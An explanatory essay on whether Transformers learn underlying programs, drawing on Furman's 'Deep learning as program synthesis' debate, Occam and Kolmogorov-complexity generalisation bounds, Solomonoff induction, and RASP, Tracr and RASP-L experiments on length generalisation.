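# Do Transformers learn an underlying program? The hypothesis and how it can be tested

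## What does it mean to say that a Transformer has learned a program?

A Transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs a probability for each symbol that could come next. Almost all current large language models are Transformers. Engineers decide how the layers fit together, and an automatic training process sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the layers compute. Nobody specifies how a trained model adds two numbers or matches a closing bracket to an opening one. Yet these models often do well on text and problems that were not in their training data. One explanation is that training encodes an algorithm in the weights that captures the rule behind the data. Other explanations are that the weights store examples or many rules of thumb.

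### How a Transformer computes and how it learns

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that training adjusts along with the other weights. The model starts with one such vector at every position in the sequence, usually combined with information about the position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream.

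Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from that position and every earlier one. The head turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the "value" vectors from the same positions. In "Anna lost her keys because she", a head could carry information about "Anna" to the position of "she".

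Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

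Training begins with random weights. The loss on each example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent computes how the average loss L would change with each weight w, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce L, using the update w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of data. Arora (2021) defines training loss as the average loss over the training sample, and test loss as the average over the whole distribution from which the sample came. In practice, researchers estimate test loss on examples kept out of training, so it is also called held-out loss.

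For text, the lowest held-out loss that any model can reach is above zero. If four continuations of a sentence are equally likely, the best possible predictor gives each a probability of one quarter and has a loss of log 4, or 2 bits, whichever one occurs. The average of this unavoidable uncertainty is the entropy of the text. A model's expected loss equals the entropy plus a penalty for the distance between its probabilities and the true ones. Held-out loss therefore cannot fall below the entropy, but training loss can, because a model that has stored its training text can give a probability close to one to the continuation that occurred there. A model that has captured the regularities in text should approach the entropy on both measures, whereas a training loss that keeps falling while held-out loss stalls or rises is a sign of memorisation. Arithmetic has no such uncertainty, so the lowest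 possible loss is zero.

### One function, several procedures

In addition modulo 113, all numbers run from 0 to 112 and larger totals wrap round, so 100 + 50 makes 150, which becomes 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. At just under 7 bits per answer, a complete table of answers takes up about 87,000 bits. A rule that gives the same answers fits in a line or two of code: add the numbers and, if the total is 113 or more, subtract 113.

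The table and the rule compute the same function: they give the same output for every possible input, so nobody can distinguish them by checking sums alone. They differ in procedure, the steps that lead from input to output, and changing their internal parts reveals the difference. Changing one entry in the table makes one answer wrong, while changing the constant in the rule from 113 to 112 shifts 6,441 answers by one each.

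In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Zach Furman uses modular addition to argue that a program cannot simply be an input-output function. A network that memorised the full addition table would give the same outputs as one that learned a general algorithm, but he would still want to call them different programs.

In practice, researchers train the network on only part of the table. If the training set holds 30% of the pairs, a network that only stores them has about 3,831 answers and no method for the other 8,938. Success on the remaining pairs therefore shows that the network does more than store the training answers, but not which procedure it uses.

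### Why the forward pass being code is not enough

Every Transformer is a program in the simple sense that its forward pass is software running on a computer. A Transformer with random weights runs the same software but outputs nonsense, so the difference between a useful model and a useless one lies in the weights.

Furman compares a network to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The architecture is like the grid, and the learned weights are like the configuration. His claim is about the circuit that training configures, which he calls the effective program.

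A commenter named Artemy pressed him on this in the discussion under *Deep learning as program synthesis*. In algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures complexity by the length of programs, a program is any string that makes a universal computer compute a function. A network's layout and weights, together with a short interpreter, are already such a program. Networks with the same architecture have the same number of parameters at the same precision, so their programs are all the same length. Artemy suggested that "short programs" really meant simple functions, and that whether a network does well on new data depends only on the function it computes.

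Furman replied by distinguishing three layers, which are the parameters, the effective program, and the function. Two networks with the same number of parameters can contain effective programs of very different sizes, because some neurons never activate and some structure is redundant. He keeps the effective program as a separate layer because gradient descent acts on the network's actual implementation. Two sets of weights that compute the same function have the same loss but can have different gradients, so further training can change them in different ways.

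Both have a point. Held-out loss depends only on outputs, so Artemy is right that two procedures with identical outputs earn identical scores. But the input-output function alone is not enough to explain why training reached those outputs, or to predict what the network will do after more training or after damage. The weakness in Furman's reply is that "effective program" has no agreed mathematical definition, which he accepts and treats as a problem for future work.

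### Furman's definition and its scope

Furman posted his essay on the forum LessWrong on 20 January 2026. Its central hypothesis is that deep learning succeeds because it performs a tractable form of program synthesis, meaning that it searches for simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data. He says the essay brings together ideas already common among researchers at leading AI laboratories, and he calls it "far from finished research".

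He defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which operates on only a few inputs. He bases this definition on what the standard models of computation have in common. A Turing machine's rule reads one cell of the tape at a time, and a gate in a Boolean circuit takes two or three bits. In each case the complexity comes from how the pieces combine, and no single piece has access to the whole problem. He argues that a piece with access to every input at once could simply be a lookup table. The pieces must be distinct, but the values passed between them may be continuous, as in an analogue computer.

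One reader objected that a Boolean circuit is weaker than a general-purpose computer, since each circuit accepts inputs of only one size. Furman agreed and amended the claim to uniform families of circuits, in which a single procedure generates a circuit for every input size. This matters for Transformers because a network that adds three-digit numbers perfectly might contain only the three-digit circuit and nothing that extends to four digits.

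Applying the definition to an actual Transformer raises two further difficulties. First, an attention head can draw on every earlier position, and a neuron in an MLP layer takes in every entry of the residual stream. Anyone who looks for a program built from pieces with few inputs therefore has to show that only a few of these inputs matter in the trained model. Second, tables can also be built from small pieces. An engineer could build the whole table for addition modulo 113 out of enough two-input gates. The rule differs from the table because it uses the same few steps for every pair of numbers. Furman stresses reuse when he discusses examples, and it belongs in the definition: a learned program is a procedure built from simple reusable steps that a trained network's weights carry out.

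The hypothesis covers more than Transformers. Furman says he is ready to defend it for standard architectures trained with the usual gradient methods on standard tasks, such as image classification and next-token prediction. The learning can be supervised (from labelled examples) or self-supervised (predicting parts of the data from other parts). He also believes, with less confidence, that the hypothesis extends to reinforcement learning and to diffusion models that generate images.

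### Synthesis or induction?

The longest dispute in the comments began with the title. A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab pointed out that "program synthesis" is an established term for practical techniques that generate programs from specifications, examples or existing code. "Program induction" would have been closer to Furman's meaning. The commenter had read the essay with the established meaning in mind and took its message to be that programs are a fancy kind of curve, which people who evolve programs by computer have said for years.

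Furman answered that this reverses his claim. It is close to trivial that a search for programs is also a search for functions. He claims that deep learning, which looks like generic curve fitting, behaves like a search over programs with a preference for simple ones. He avoided the word "induction" because it suggests predicting sequences, and because idealised theories of induction enumerate candidates, whereas he expects gradient descent to build a program in stages. The commenter replied that a standard course on program synthesis teaches brute-force enumeration first. The commenter is right about the established usage, and "synthesis" does not by itself convey the distinction Furman wants.

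After a second reading, the commenter dropped the objection and was surprised that anybody disagreed. The commenter could not see what else networks might be doing other than searching for solutions made of parts, with a bias towards simple ones. The commenter expected networks to be about as modular as biological systems, with a good deal of odd coupling and fragility, and to find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest. Furman's impression is that many people at the leading laboratories would agree, that most machine learning practitioners still think of networks as black-box function approximators, and that there is no scientific consensus.

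### Earlier versions of the idea

The link between short descriptions and good generalisation long predates the Transformer. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) presented a training algorithm that looks for large connected regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. The weights in such a region need little precision, so a short message can specify them. The researchers therefore argued that networks in flat regions should overfit less.

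Jürgen Schmidhuber went further in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. His method searched at random for programs that quickly computed a network's weights, favouring short ones. On some toy problems, the resulting networks generalised better than those produced by earlier algorithms, but he wrote that large applications would need much more work to become feasible. In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber later replaced his assembler-like language with one whose instructions describe the weights as combinations of waves.

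This line of research differs from Furman's hypothesis in that Schmidhuber's short program produces the weights, while Furman's program is the one the weights implement. A network could have one without the other. For example, weights that look irregular and are hard to compress might still implement a simple algorithm.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, related the idea to ordinary training in an MIT lecture, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*. He began from the principle that the shortest program that does very well on the data will generalise best. He considered a direct search for this program "completely off the table", because a small edit to a program can change its behaviour entirely. But backpropagation, which computes the gradients, can find small circuits through many small changes, he said.

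He returned to the subject in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. He argued that good compressors make good predictors, and took Kolmogorov complexity as the ideal case. According to one viewer's notes, *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, an audience member pointed out that the order of the data affects how a network trains but has no effect on Kolmogorov complexity.

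A similar disagreement appears in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion between Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry. Solomonoff induction is an idealised, uncomputable method of prediction that weights every program by its length. Lucius proposed that simple functions take up far more of a network's weight space than complicated ones, which would favour them before any training. Kaarel and Dmitry answered that what gradient descent can find matters at least as much, and Lucius agreed.

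### Three claims

"Transformers learn programs" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

- **Existence:** some trained networks contain a learned program.
- **Explanation:** where a network has a low held-out loss, the program is the reason for it.
- **Generality:** this is what usually happens when networks generalise.

One well-checked example would show that a Transformer can learn a program. The program might still not explain the network's behavior, because other components could produce most of the correct answers. Researchers can test this with a causal intervention, disabling or altering the proposed program inside the network and checking whether performance on held-out data suffers in the expected way. Researchers also tend to choose small networks and clean mathematical tasks because these are the easiest to take apart, so a handful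 of such cases is weak evidence about how common learned programs are in large models trained on text.

Furman's hypothesis is that the generality claim is true because training is biased towards simple programs. He thinks the existence claim is very hard to dispute, but concedes that the known examples could still be strange edge cases. He also argues that failure to find clean structure in most networks doesn't count against his hypothesis, since the tools may be unsuited to the way networks represent things. He may be right, but this means that support for the generality claim has to come from predictions that could fail.

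Artemy pointed out that if a general preference for simplicity explained generalisation, the choice of architecture and the use of data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) should matter little. Both do seem to matter, which suggests that networks also need biases suited to the particular problem. This casts doubt on whether simplicity fully explains generalisation, but it doesn't bear on whether a Transformer has learned a program.

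### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative to a learned program is a **lookup table**, which stores an answer for each training input and has no method for any other input. On addition modulo 113, it would get every training pair right but would have to guess on held-out pairs, getting about one in 113 right. On text, its held-out score could be misleadingly high if passages from the training data also appeared in the held-out set.

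A network might instead **interpolate between stored examples**, blending the answers to the stored inputs nearest to a new one. This works well where similar inputs have similar answers. It fails badly on modular addition if "near" means numerically near. Modulo 113, 100 + 12 gives 112 and 100 + 14 gives 1. The average of those answers is 56.5, but the right answer for 100 + 13 is 0. A network can, however, learn its own measure of nearness. If training arranged the numbers so that 112 and 0 were neighbours, interpolation could succeed, and the arrangement would then encode much of the rule.

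The third possibility is a collection of **heuristics**, rules that each give the right answer on only some inputs. "If both numbers are below 57, add them" is correct for 3,249 of the 12,769 pairs and gives no answer for the rest. Another heuristic is to reuse the stored answer for the same two numbers in the opposite order. If the training set is a random 30% of the pairs, this would solve about 30% of the held-out pairs, far above chance, even though it does not account for how sums wrap round.

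| Explanation | New inputs similar to the training data | Inputs far from the training data | Effect of altering one internal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Chance | Chance | One stored answer changes |
| Interpolation | Good where stored examples are dense, worse where they are sparse | Poor | Answers shift around one stored example |
| Many heuristics | Right where some rule applies, wrong in patches | Erratic | Answers change for the inputs that one rule covers |
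| Learned program | Right throughout, with held-out loss close to training loss | Right for as long as every step still works | Answers change wherever the step is in use, in the way the program implies |

Training loss and held-out loss can both fall under any of the last three explanations, so seeing both fall rules out little besides the lookup table. Inputs far from the training data distinguish the explanations better, but a failure on them is ambiguous. A network may use a correct procedure and still fail on a long input because it never trained on the later positions.

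The boundaries are also less sharp than they appear in the table. A program can contain special cases, and a set of heuristics that share enough steps starts to resemble a program. More than one explanation can be true of the same model. No rule yields the capital of Mongolia from the capitals of other countries, so a language model that answers correctly without outside help must have stored the fact, even if it uses procedures to parse the question. For large language models, the generality claim is therefore best read as being about how much of their success on new text comes from reusable procedures.

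## Why would a short program do well on both training and held-out data?

If a table of answers and a rule both get every training example right, training loss doesn't distinguish them, so something else has to favour the rule, and the usual candidate is its shorter length. A short program is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, and under some assumptions this puts a provable limit on its error on new examples.

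### Many functions fit the same examples

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19. A learner has to work out an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18. It has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, so that 0 gives 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits all three examples, and it gives 9 for an input of 0. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit (about 288 quintillion), and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0, so a learner that treats them all as equally likely can only guess at that answer.

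Mathematicians call such results No Free Lunch theorems. Any learner that beats chance on some problems must have an inductive bias, meaning a preference among functions that fit the data equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a learner cannot get its first bias from experience with earlier problems, because learning from those problems is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies to it.

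### The random-label experiment

Perhaps the architecture supplies the bias, because a neural network cannot represent most of the functions that fit the training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained the same networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones.

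One network was a small version of Inception, an image classifier, with 1,649,402 weights. Without weight decay or altered copies of the images, it reached 100% training accuracy on both sets of labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, about chance for ten classes. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger version of the network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

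Both runs used the same architecture and training settings, so these cannot by themselves explain why only one network generalised. Adding weight decay and randomly cropped images raised test accuracy on the true labels to 89.05%, a modest gain for a network that already generalised well. None of these networks was a Transformer, but the argument applies to any architecture that can fit random labels.

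Description length can differ between the run with random labels and the run with true labels. Random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 166,000 bits of information, or log₂ 10 bits per image, and almost no set of random labels has a much shorter description. A network that reproduces them must therefore store roughly that much information. It has more than enough capacity, since 1.6 million weights at 32 bits each come to about 53 million bits. A much shorter description may be enough to produce the true labels from the images.

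### The Occam bound

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. To state it mathematically, we fix a language in which every hypothesis, here a function from inputs to answers, has a description in bits. Each description must be self-delimiting, meaning that a reader can tell where it ends. Suppose a hypothesis of L bits answers m independent training examples correctly. The argument has three steps.

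1. Take one hypothesis whose true error rate is above ε. The probability that it gets all m examples right is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. At most 2^L hypotheses have descriptions of L bits. The probability that any of the bad ones fits all m examples is therefore at most 2^L × e^(−εm).
3. Set this probability equal to a small number δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit hypothesis that fits all the examples has

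error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The same formula holds for descriptions of all lengths at once if each hypothesis receives a fraction 2^(−L) of δ, because these fractions add up to at most one in a self-delimiting language. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) stresses that each hypothesis then has its own guarantee, which depends on its length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the intuition that a description much shorter than N bits is unlikely to encode N random labels.

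Real data is noisy, so a good hypothesis may not fit every example. For a loss that lies between 0 and 1, a similar argument gives

held-out loss ≤ training loss + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where held-out loss means the average over the whole source of the data. A short description therefore keeps the two losses close together, and a good fit to the training data makes both of them low.

### The bound for addition modulo 113

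If δ is 0.05 for the 3,831 training pairs from the addition table, and the rule takes 500 bits to write down (about 60 characters of code), then L ln 2 is about 347 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The bound is therefore 350 / 3,831, or about 9%. A table of the training answers takes about 26,100 bits, which gives a bound of 4.7. That bound is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. With this many examples, any description longer than about 5,500 bits also gives a bound above 1.

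The 9% bound applies to the whole table of 12,769 pairs. The rule makes no mistakes on the training pairs, so any errors would fall among the other 8,938, where the rate could reach 13%. The rule's actual error rate is zero. The bound is loose because it has to cover every 500-bit hypothesis, including the worst one that happens to fit the training pairs.

### Independence and the choice of language

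The training examples have to be drawn independently from the same source as the new ones. If the 3,831 examples were really 100 pairs repeated many times, only 100 would count as evidence, and the bound for the 500-bit rule would rise from 9% to 350%, again above 100%. A random split of the addition table is safe, since drawing pairs without repeats makes it slightly harder for a bad rule to fit all the training examples. Text is more of a problem because websites copy articles from each other and neighbouring sentences share a subject, so the number of tokens overstates the amount of independent evidence.

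The language also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise a researcher could invent a language that encodes the whole table of training answers in one bit. The formula would then give an error bound of 0.1%, although the table's actual error, with guesses for the missing pairs, is about 69%. The bound also varies between legitimate languages. In Python the rule is (a+b)%113, which takes 80 bits including a character to mark the end, and the bound falls to 1.5%.

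*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that calling an individual trained model "simple" does not explain why it generalises, although such results are commonly used that way. The classical guarantees depend on how flexible a class of hypotheses is, and a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions. In the modulo 19 example, 361 functions have the form a₁x + a₀, and another 361 have the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both classes give the same protection against overfitting. Similarly, the Occam bound works because only a few hypotheses can have short names, whatever those hypotheses are.

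Occam's razor can explain a Transformer's success only if the rules behind real data have short descriptions in a language suited to what Transformers compute. This factual claim is plausible for arithmetic but much harder to check for English.

### Kolmogorov complexity

One way to settle the choice of language is to use a general-purpose programming language and describe each function by the shortest program that computes it. The function's description length L is then its Kolmogorov complexity, K, measured on some universal computer (one that can carry out any algorithm).

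Changing the computer changes K by at most a constant, because one universal computer can run an interpreter for another. This constant can matter when there are few examples. With 3,831 examples, a 5,000-bit interpreter would raise the bound for the 500-bit rule to almost 1, but with a billion examples it would make almost no difference.

No program can compute K for every object. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds some threshold, such as a trillion bits. Stating even a huge threshold takes very little code, so we can choose one larger than the length of the search program. The search program would then print the string using fewer bits than the shortest program that prints it, which is a contradiction.

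A direct search for the shortest program fails because some candidates run forever, and no general method can identify them all. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual compromise, which is to limit time and memory. This makes the search finite, and the length of the shortest program it finds falls towards the Kolmogorov complexity, K, as the limits rise.

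### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a complete method of prediction. Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of all programs rather than choosing one, and gives a program of k bits a weight of about 2^(−k). It does not assume that the data points are independent.

Its guarantee takes one line to prove. Let ν(x) be the probability that one program gives to the whole sequence x, and let ξ(x) be the probability that the average gives to it. The average contains the term 2^(−k)ν(x) and no negative terms, so ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−k)ν(x). Taking logarithms gives

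−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + k.

However long the sequence, Solomonoff induction's average prediction loses at most k bits more in total than a k-bit program does. Researchers call this extra loss regret. Suppose a 500-bit program gives the correct answer to every sum modulo 113. A learner that guesses evenly loses 6.8 bits per answer, so its total loss passes 500 bits at the 74th answer. Given the questions, Solomonoff induction never loses more than about 500 bits in total, even after a billion answers.

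Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, examine sequences in which only some bits follow a rule, such as random bits that each appear twice. Earlier work had shown that the errors on the predictable bits shrink to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that, for some patterns, the sum of these errors still grows without limit. Text also mixes predictable and unpredictable symbols, so the total error on it may not stay finite, as it does for fully determined sequences.

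No computer can run the method, and no computable predictor can match its guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues recall the standard argument. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence of bits by always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. But a fixed program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and choosing the less likely bit, so that program predicts the sequence perfectly. The predictor's regret, which is its extra loss compared with that program, therefore grows without limit.

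To deal with the choice of language, Ebtekar and colleagues give the programs access to everything the learner already has, including its software and data. A program counts as short if it can look up what it needs. They prove that, up to a constant, a rival can do better only if its code contains more information about the data. This makes simplicity relative to a learner's background knowledge, which seems a reasonable compromise for a definition that anyone could apply to a real system.

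### How long is the description of a trained network?

A Transformer's weights are a long description of the function it computes. Even a small model with 200,000 weights takes 6.4 million bits at 32 bits each, more than a thousand times the limit at which the bound for modular addition becomes useless. But the bound concerns the model's outputs, so we can instead use the length of any shorter description that computes the same function.

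*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compresses trained image networks and uses the compressed size as L. This produced the first informative guarantees for practical image networks, though they apply to the compressed networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extends the approach to language models. The compressed size shows how much information the network needs, but a small file could still contain a collection of heuristics.

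In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure a network's complexity from its training run. They train on the first block of examples, record the loss on the next block, add that block to the training set and repeat. They then subtract the final network's training loss from the accumulated loss, and use the difference, called the regret, to estimate the information in the model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between this regret and the gap between training and test performance was above 0.9. This is partly expected, because the network predicts each block before training on it, so the recorded losses are already losses on held-out data.

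In some networks, the size of the weights also limits the length of the description. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly until they stop, with weights of fixed precision. Most of the description records where the non-zero weights are. If there are 1,000 of them, each position takes about 10 bits, however large the network is. For functions with high Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest possible total weight size is proportional to K / log₂ K. This links weight decay to short programs, but only for the weights with the smallest possible total size, which training may never reach.

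### Training for a short description

Researchers can also make description length part of the training objective. In a two-part code, a sender transmits a model and then the extra information the receiver needs to recover the answers from the model's predictions. The total message length is L bits for the model plus its total loss in bits. For the 3,831 sums, the rule takes 500 bits and leaves nothing to correct, while the table takes 26,100 bits. A model that guesses evenly takes very few bits to describe, but correcting its guesses takes another 26,100.

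It is difficult to decide how many bits to assign to a set of weights. Shaw and colleagues proved that Transformers have suitable assignments, for which the lowest achievable total description length comes within a constant of the best program's as the model's resources grow. For the proof, they compiled a simulator of a general-purpose computer into the weights and stored the program in extra tokens placed before the input. They then built a version of the scheme that ordinary gradient methods can optimise, in which weights take fewer bits to describe when they cluster around a few values.

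They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the model | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | Not reported | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

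The solution with hand-set weights scored far better on the objective and was the only one that worked on longer strings. Training from random weights ended in a solution that took about 3,000 times as many bits. In a simpler test on a two-layer network, the clusters of weight values merged into one, which may partly explain why training missed the shorter solution. Parity is only one task, and an unusually hard one for Transformers, but in this case the problem was clearly with the search and not the objective.

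### Where the guarantee stops

The Occam bound applies to a short program once training has found one, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. In grokking, networks fit all their training examples long before their held-out accuracy jumps, so a network can fit its data well before it learns a general rule. Any explanation of how ordinary training finds short programs has to rely on a simplicity bias in gradient descent.

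A program can have a low held-out loss without being short. For example, someone who records the temperature every minute can estimate it at any moment in between by averaging the two nearest readings. The estimates are good because temperature changes slowly, but the list of readings grows as fast as the data, so using its length as L never gives a useful bound.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when new inputs come from a different source than the training data. Suppose that every training pair for addition modulo 113 uses numbers from 0 to 56. No sum exceeds 112, so plain addition fits all the examples. Its description is shorter than that of the full rule, so a preference for short programs would select it. It also gets every held-out pair from that range right, but on the full table it gets 6,328 of the 12,769 pairs wrong.

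## Which programs can a Transformer express, and which does it learn?

A program's length depends on the programming language, and ordinary languages are a poor match for a Transformer. A Python program can repeat a loop a million times, but a Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a language designed to have the same limits as the network. Other researchers have since made smaller versions of RASP, which predict fairly well which rules a Transformer will apply correctly to inputs longer than any in its training data.

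### The operations of RASP

Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry for each position in the input. RASP's basic operations correspond to parts of a Transformer.

| Operation | What it does | Example | Part of the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element-wise | Computes a new entry at each position from the entries already there | [1, 2, 3] + [4, 5, 6] = [5, 7, 9] | MLP layer |
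| Select | Compares a query at each position with a key at each position and marks the pairs that meet a condition | Mark every pair of positions with the same letter | An attention head's comparison of queries and keys |
| Aggregate | Averages the values at the marked positions | Marked values of 10 and 20 give 15 | The head's average of the value vectors |

Programs often need to count how many positions a select operation has marked, but attention can only average values. Weiss and colleagues solve this by using a marker at the start of the input. Suppose a head attends equally to c marked positions and the start marker, and the value is 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else. The average is then 1/(c + 1), which an MLP layer can convert into c.

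RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs. A program can chain many operations, but it takes the same number of steps on every input, as a Transformer does.

### Finding the most frequent letter

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, give a three-line program for finding the most frequent token in a sequence.

1. At each position, count how often the token there has appeared so far.
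2. Find the position with the highest count.
3. Output the token at that position.

On the word "pepper", the counting step works as follows. As in an attention head, each position can select only itself and earlier positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | p | e | p | p | e | r |
| Positions with the same letter so far | 1 | 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 5 | 6 |
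| Count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At position 4, the head averages over three marked positions and the start marker, which gives 1/4, so the count is 3. The last position can attend to all six counts, so it finds the highest one at position 4 and retrieves the letter there, p. The same three lines work for a string of any length.

### Tracr turns programs into weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out which layers and heads a RASP program needs, but did not produce the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces them. The compiler first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each can take. It then turns element-wise operations into MLP blocks and each pair of select and aggregate operations into an attention head. Finally, it assigns these blocks and heads to layers, gives every variable its own part of the residual stream,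 and writes out the weight matrices.

One of their examples computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. The input takes up 12 of them, and the other two hold the program's variables: whether the current token is an "x", and the fraction. An MLP layer computes the first variable, and an attention head averages it to get the second.

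Tracr compiles a program into Transformer weights, which proves that a Transformer can represent the program, because anyone can run the weights and check the answers. But this doesn't show that training would produce these weights, and Lindner and colleagues claim only that such weights "could, in principle, be learned". The compiled networks also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in standard Transformers, and work only for a fixed vocabulary and maximum length. Researchers also use these networks to test methods for recovering programs from weights.

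Weiss and colleagues had already compared their RASP programs with trained networks on eight tasks, such as reversing and sorting sequences. They gave each network as many layers and heads as the program needed. The best of four networks scored above 99.5% on seven tasks, but the attention patterns clearly matched the program only on the task of counting how often each token appears. On the reversal task, one head matched and another did not.

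Networks trained to sort seem to have found a different solution from the programmer's. The RASP program needs two layers, but networks with one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy. They seem to have counted how often each token appeared and written the tokens out in order, which was feasible because the alphabet was small. On three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to copy the program's attention patterns. These networks learned similar patterns and scored at least 99%. Transformers could therefore learn the intended programs, but with ordinary training they often learned something else.

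### The RASP-L conjecture

RASP allows some operations that a Transformer can represent but would struggle to learn. For example, a RASP program can divide a position number by two, which may require different weights for different input lengths. Zhou and colleagues removed such operations to make RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable". In RASP-L, values other than positions must be small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic with positions.

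They conjectured that a Transformer that has fully learned a task at its training lengths is likely to length-generalise under three conditions:

1. A single Transformer can perform the task at every length.
2. The solution has a simple RASP-L program.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it and then fails on other inputs.

The conjecture is based on a version of Occam's razor, in which training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. The conjecture was tested on seven tasks.

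| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Results on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at length 150 after training up to length 60 |
| Find the most frequent token | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to length 10 |
| Copy a sequence without repeats | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to length 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to length 35 |
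| Copy a sequence of only two tokens | None found | Fails |
| Add decimal numbers | None found | No better than chance on inputs 5 or more tokens longer |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance on inputs 5 or more tokens longer |

Copying shows how a small change to a task can matter. If no token repeats, the network can search the original sequence for the token it has just written and copy the one that follows. If the sequence is built from only two distinct tokens, this search finds many matches, so the network has to keep track of exact positions, which RASP-L does not allow.

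Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to predict which changes would help. They labelled the digits in addition problems so that the network could match them up, and compared writing the answer from the last digit with writing it from the first. If the network writes the last digit first, it can work out each carry from the digit it has just written. If it writes the first digit first, it may have to follow a carry through the whole number, as in 381 + 619 = 1000, and the RASP-L program is much longer. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most networks that wrote the answer backwards were perfect after training on slightly more than 40 digits. Networks that wrote it forwards failed, but succeeded once the training data included many more long carries. These results are stronger evidence than the table because the researchers changed the program length or the variety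 of the data, and performance changed in the predicted direction.

Another experiment tested whether program length or polynomial degree better predicts what a Transformer learns. The task was to decide whether all 20 bits in a string were 1, but in the training data the last five bits were always 1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits this data ignores those five bits, while the shortest RASP-L program checks the whole string for a 0. On strings whose only 0 was among the last five bits, the trained Transformer was right every time, as the RASP-L measure predicted.

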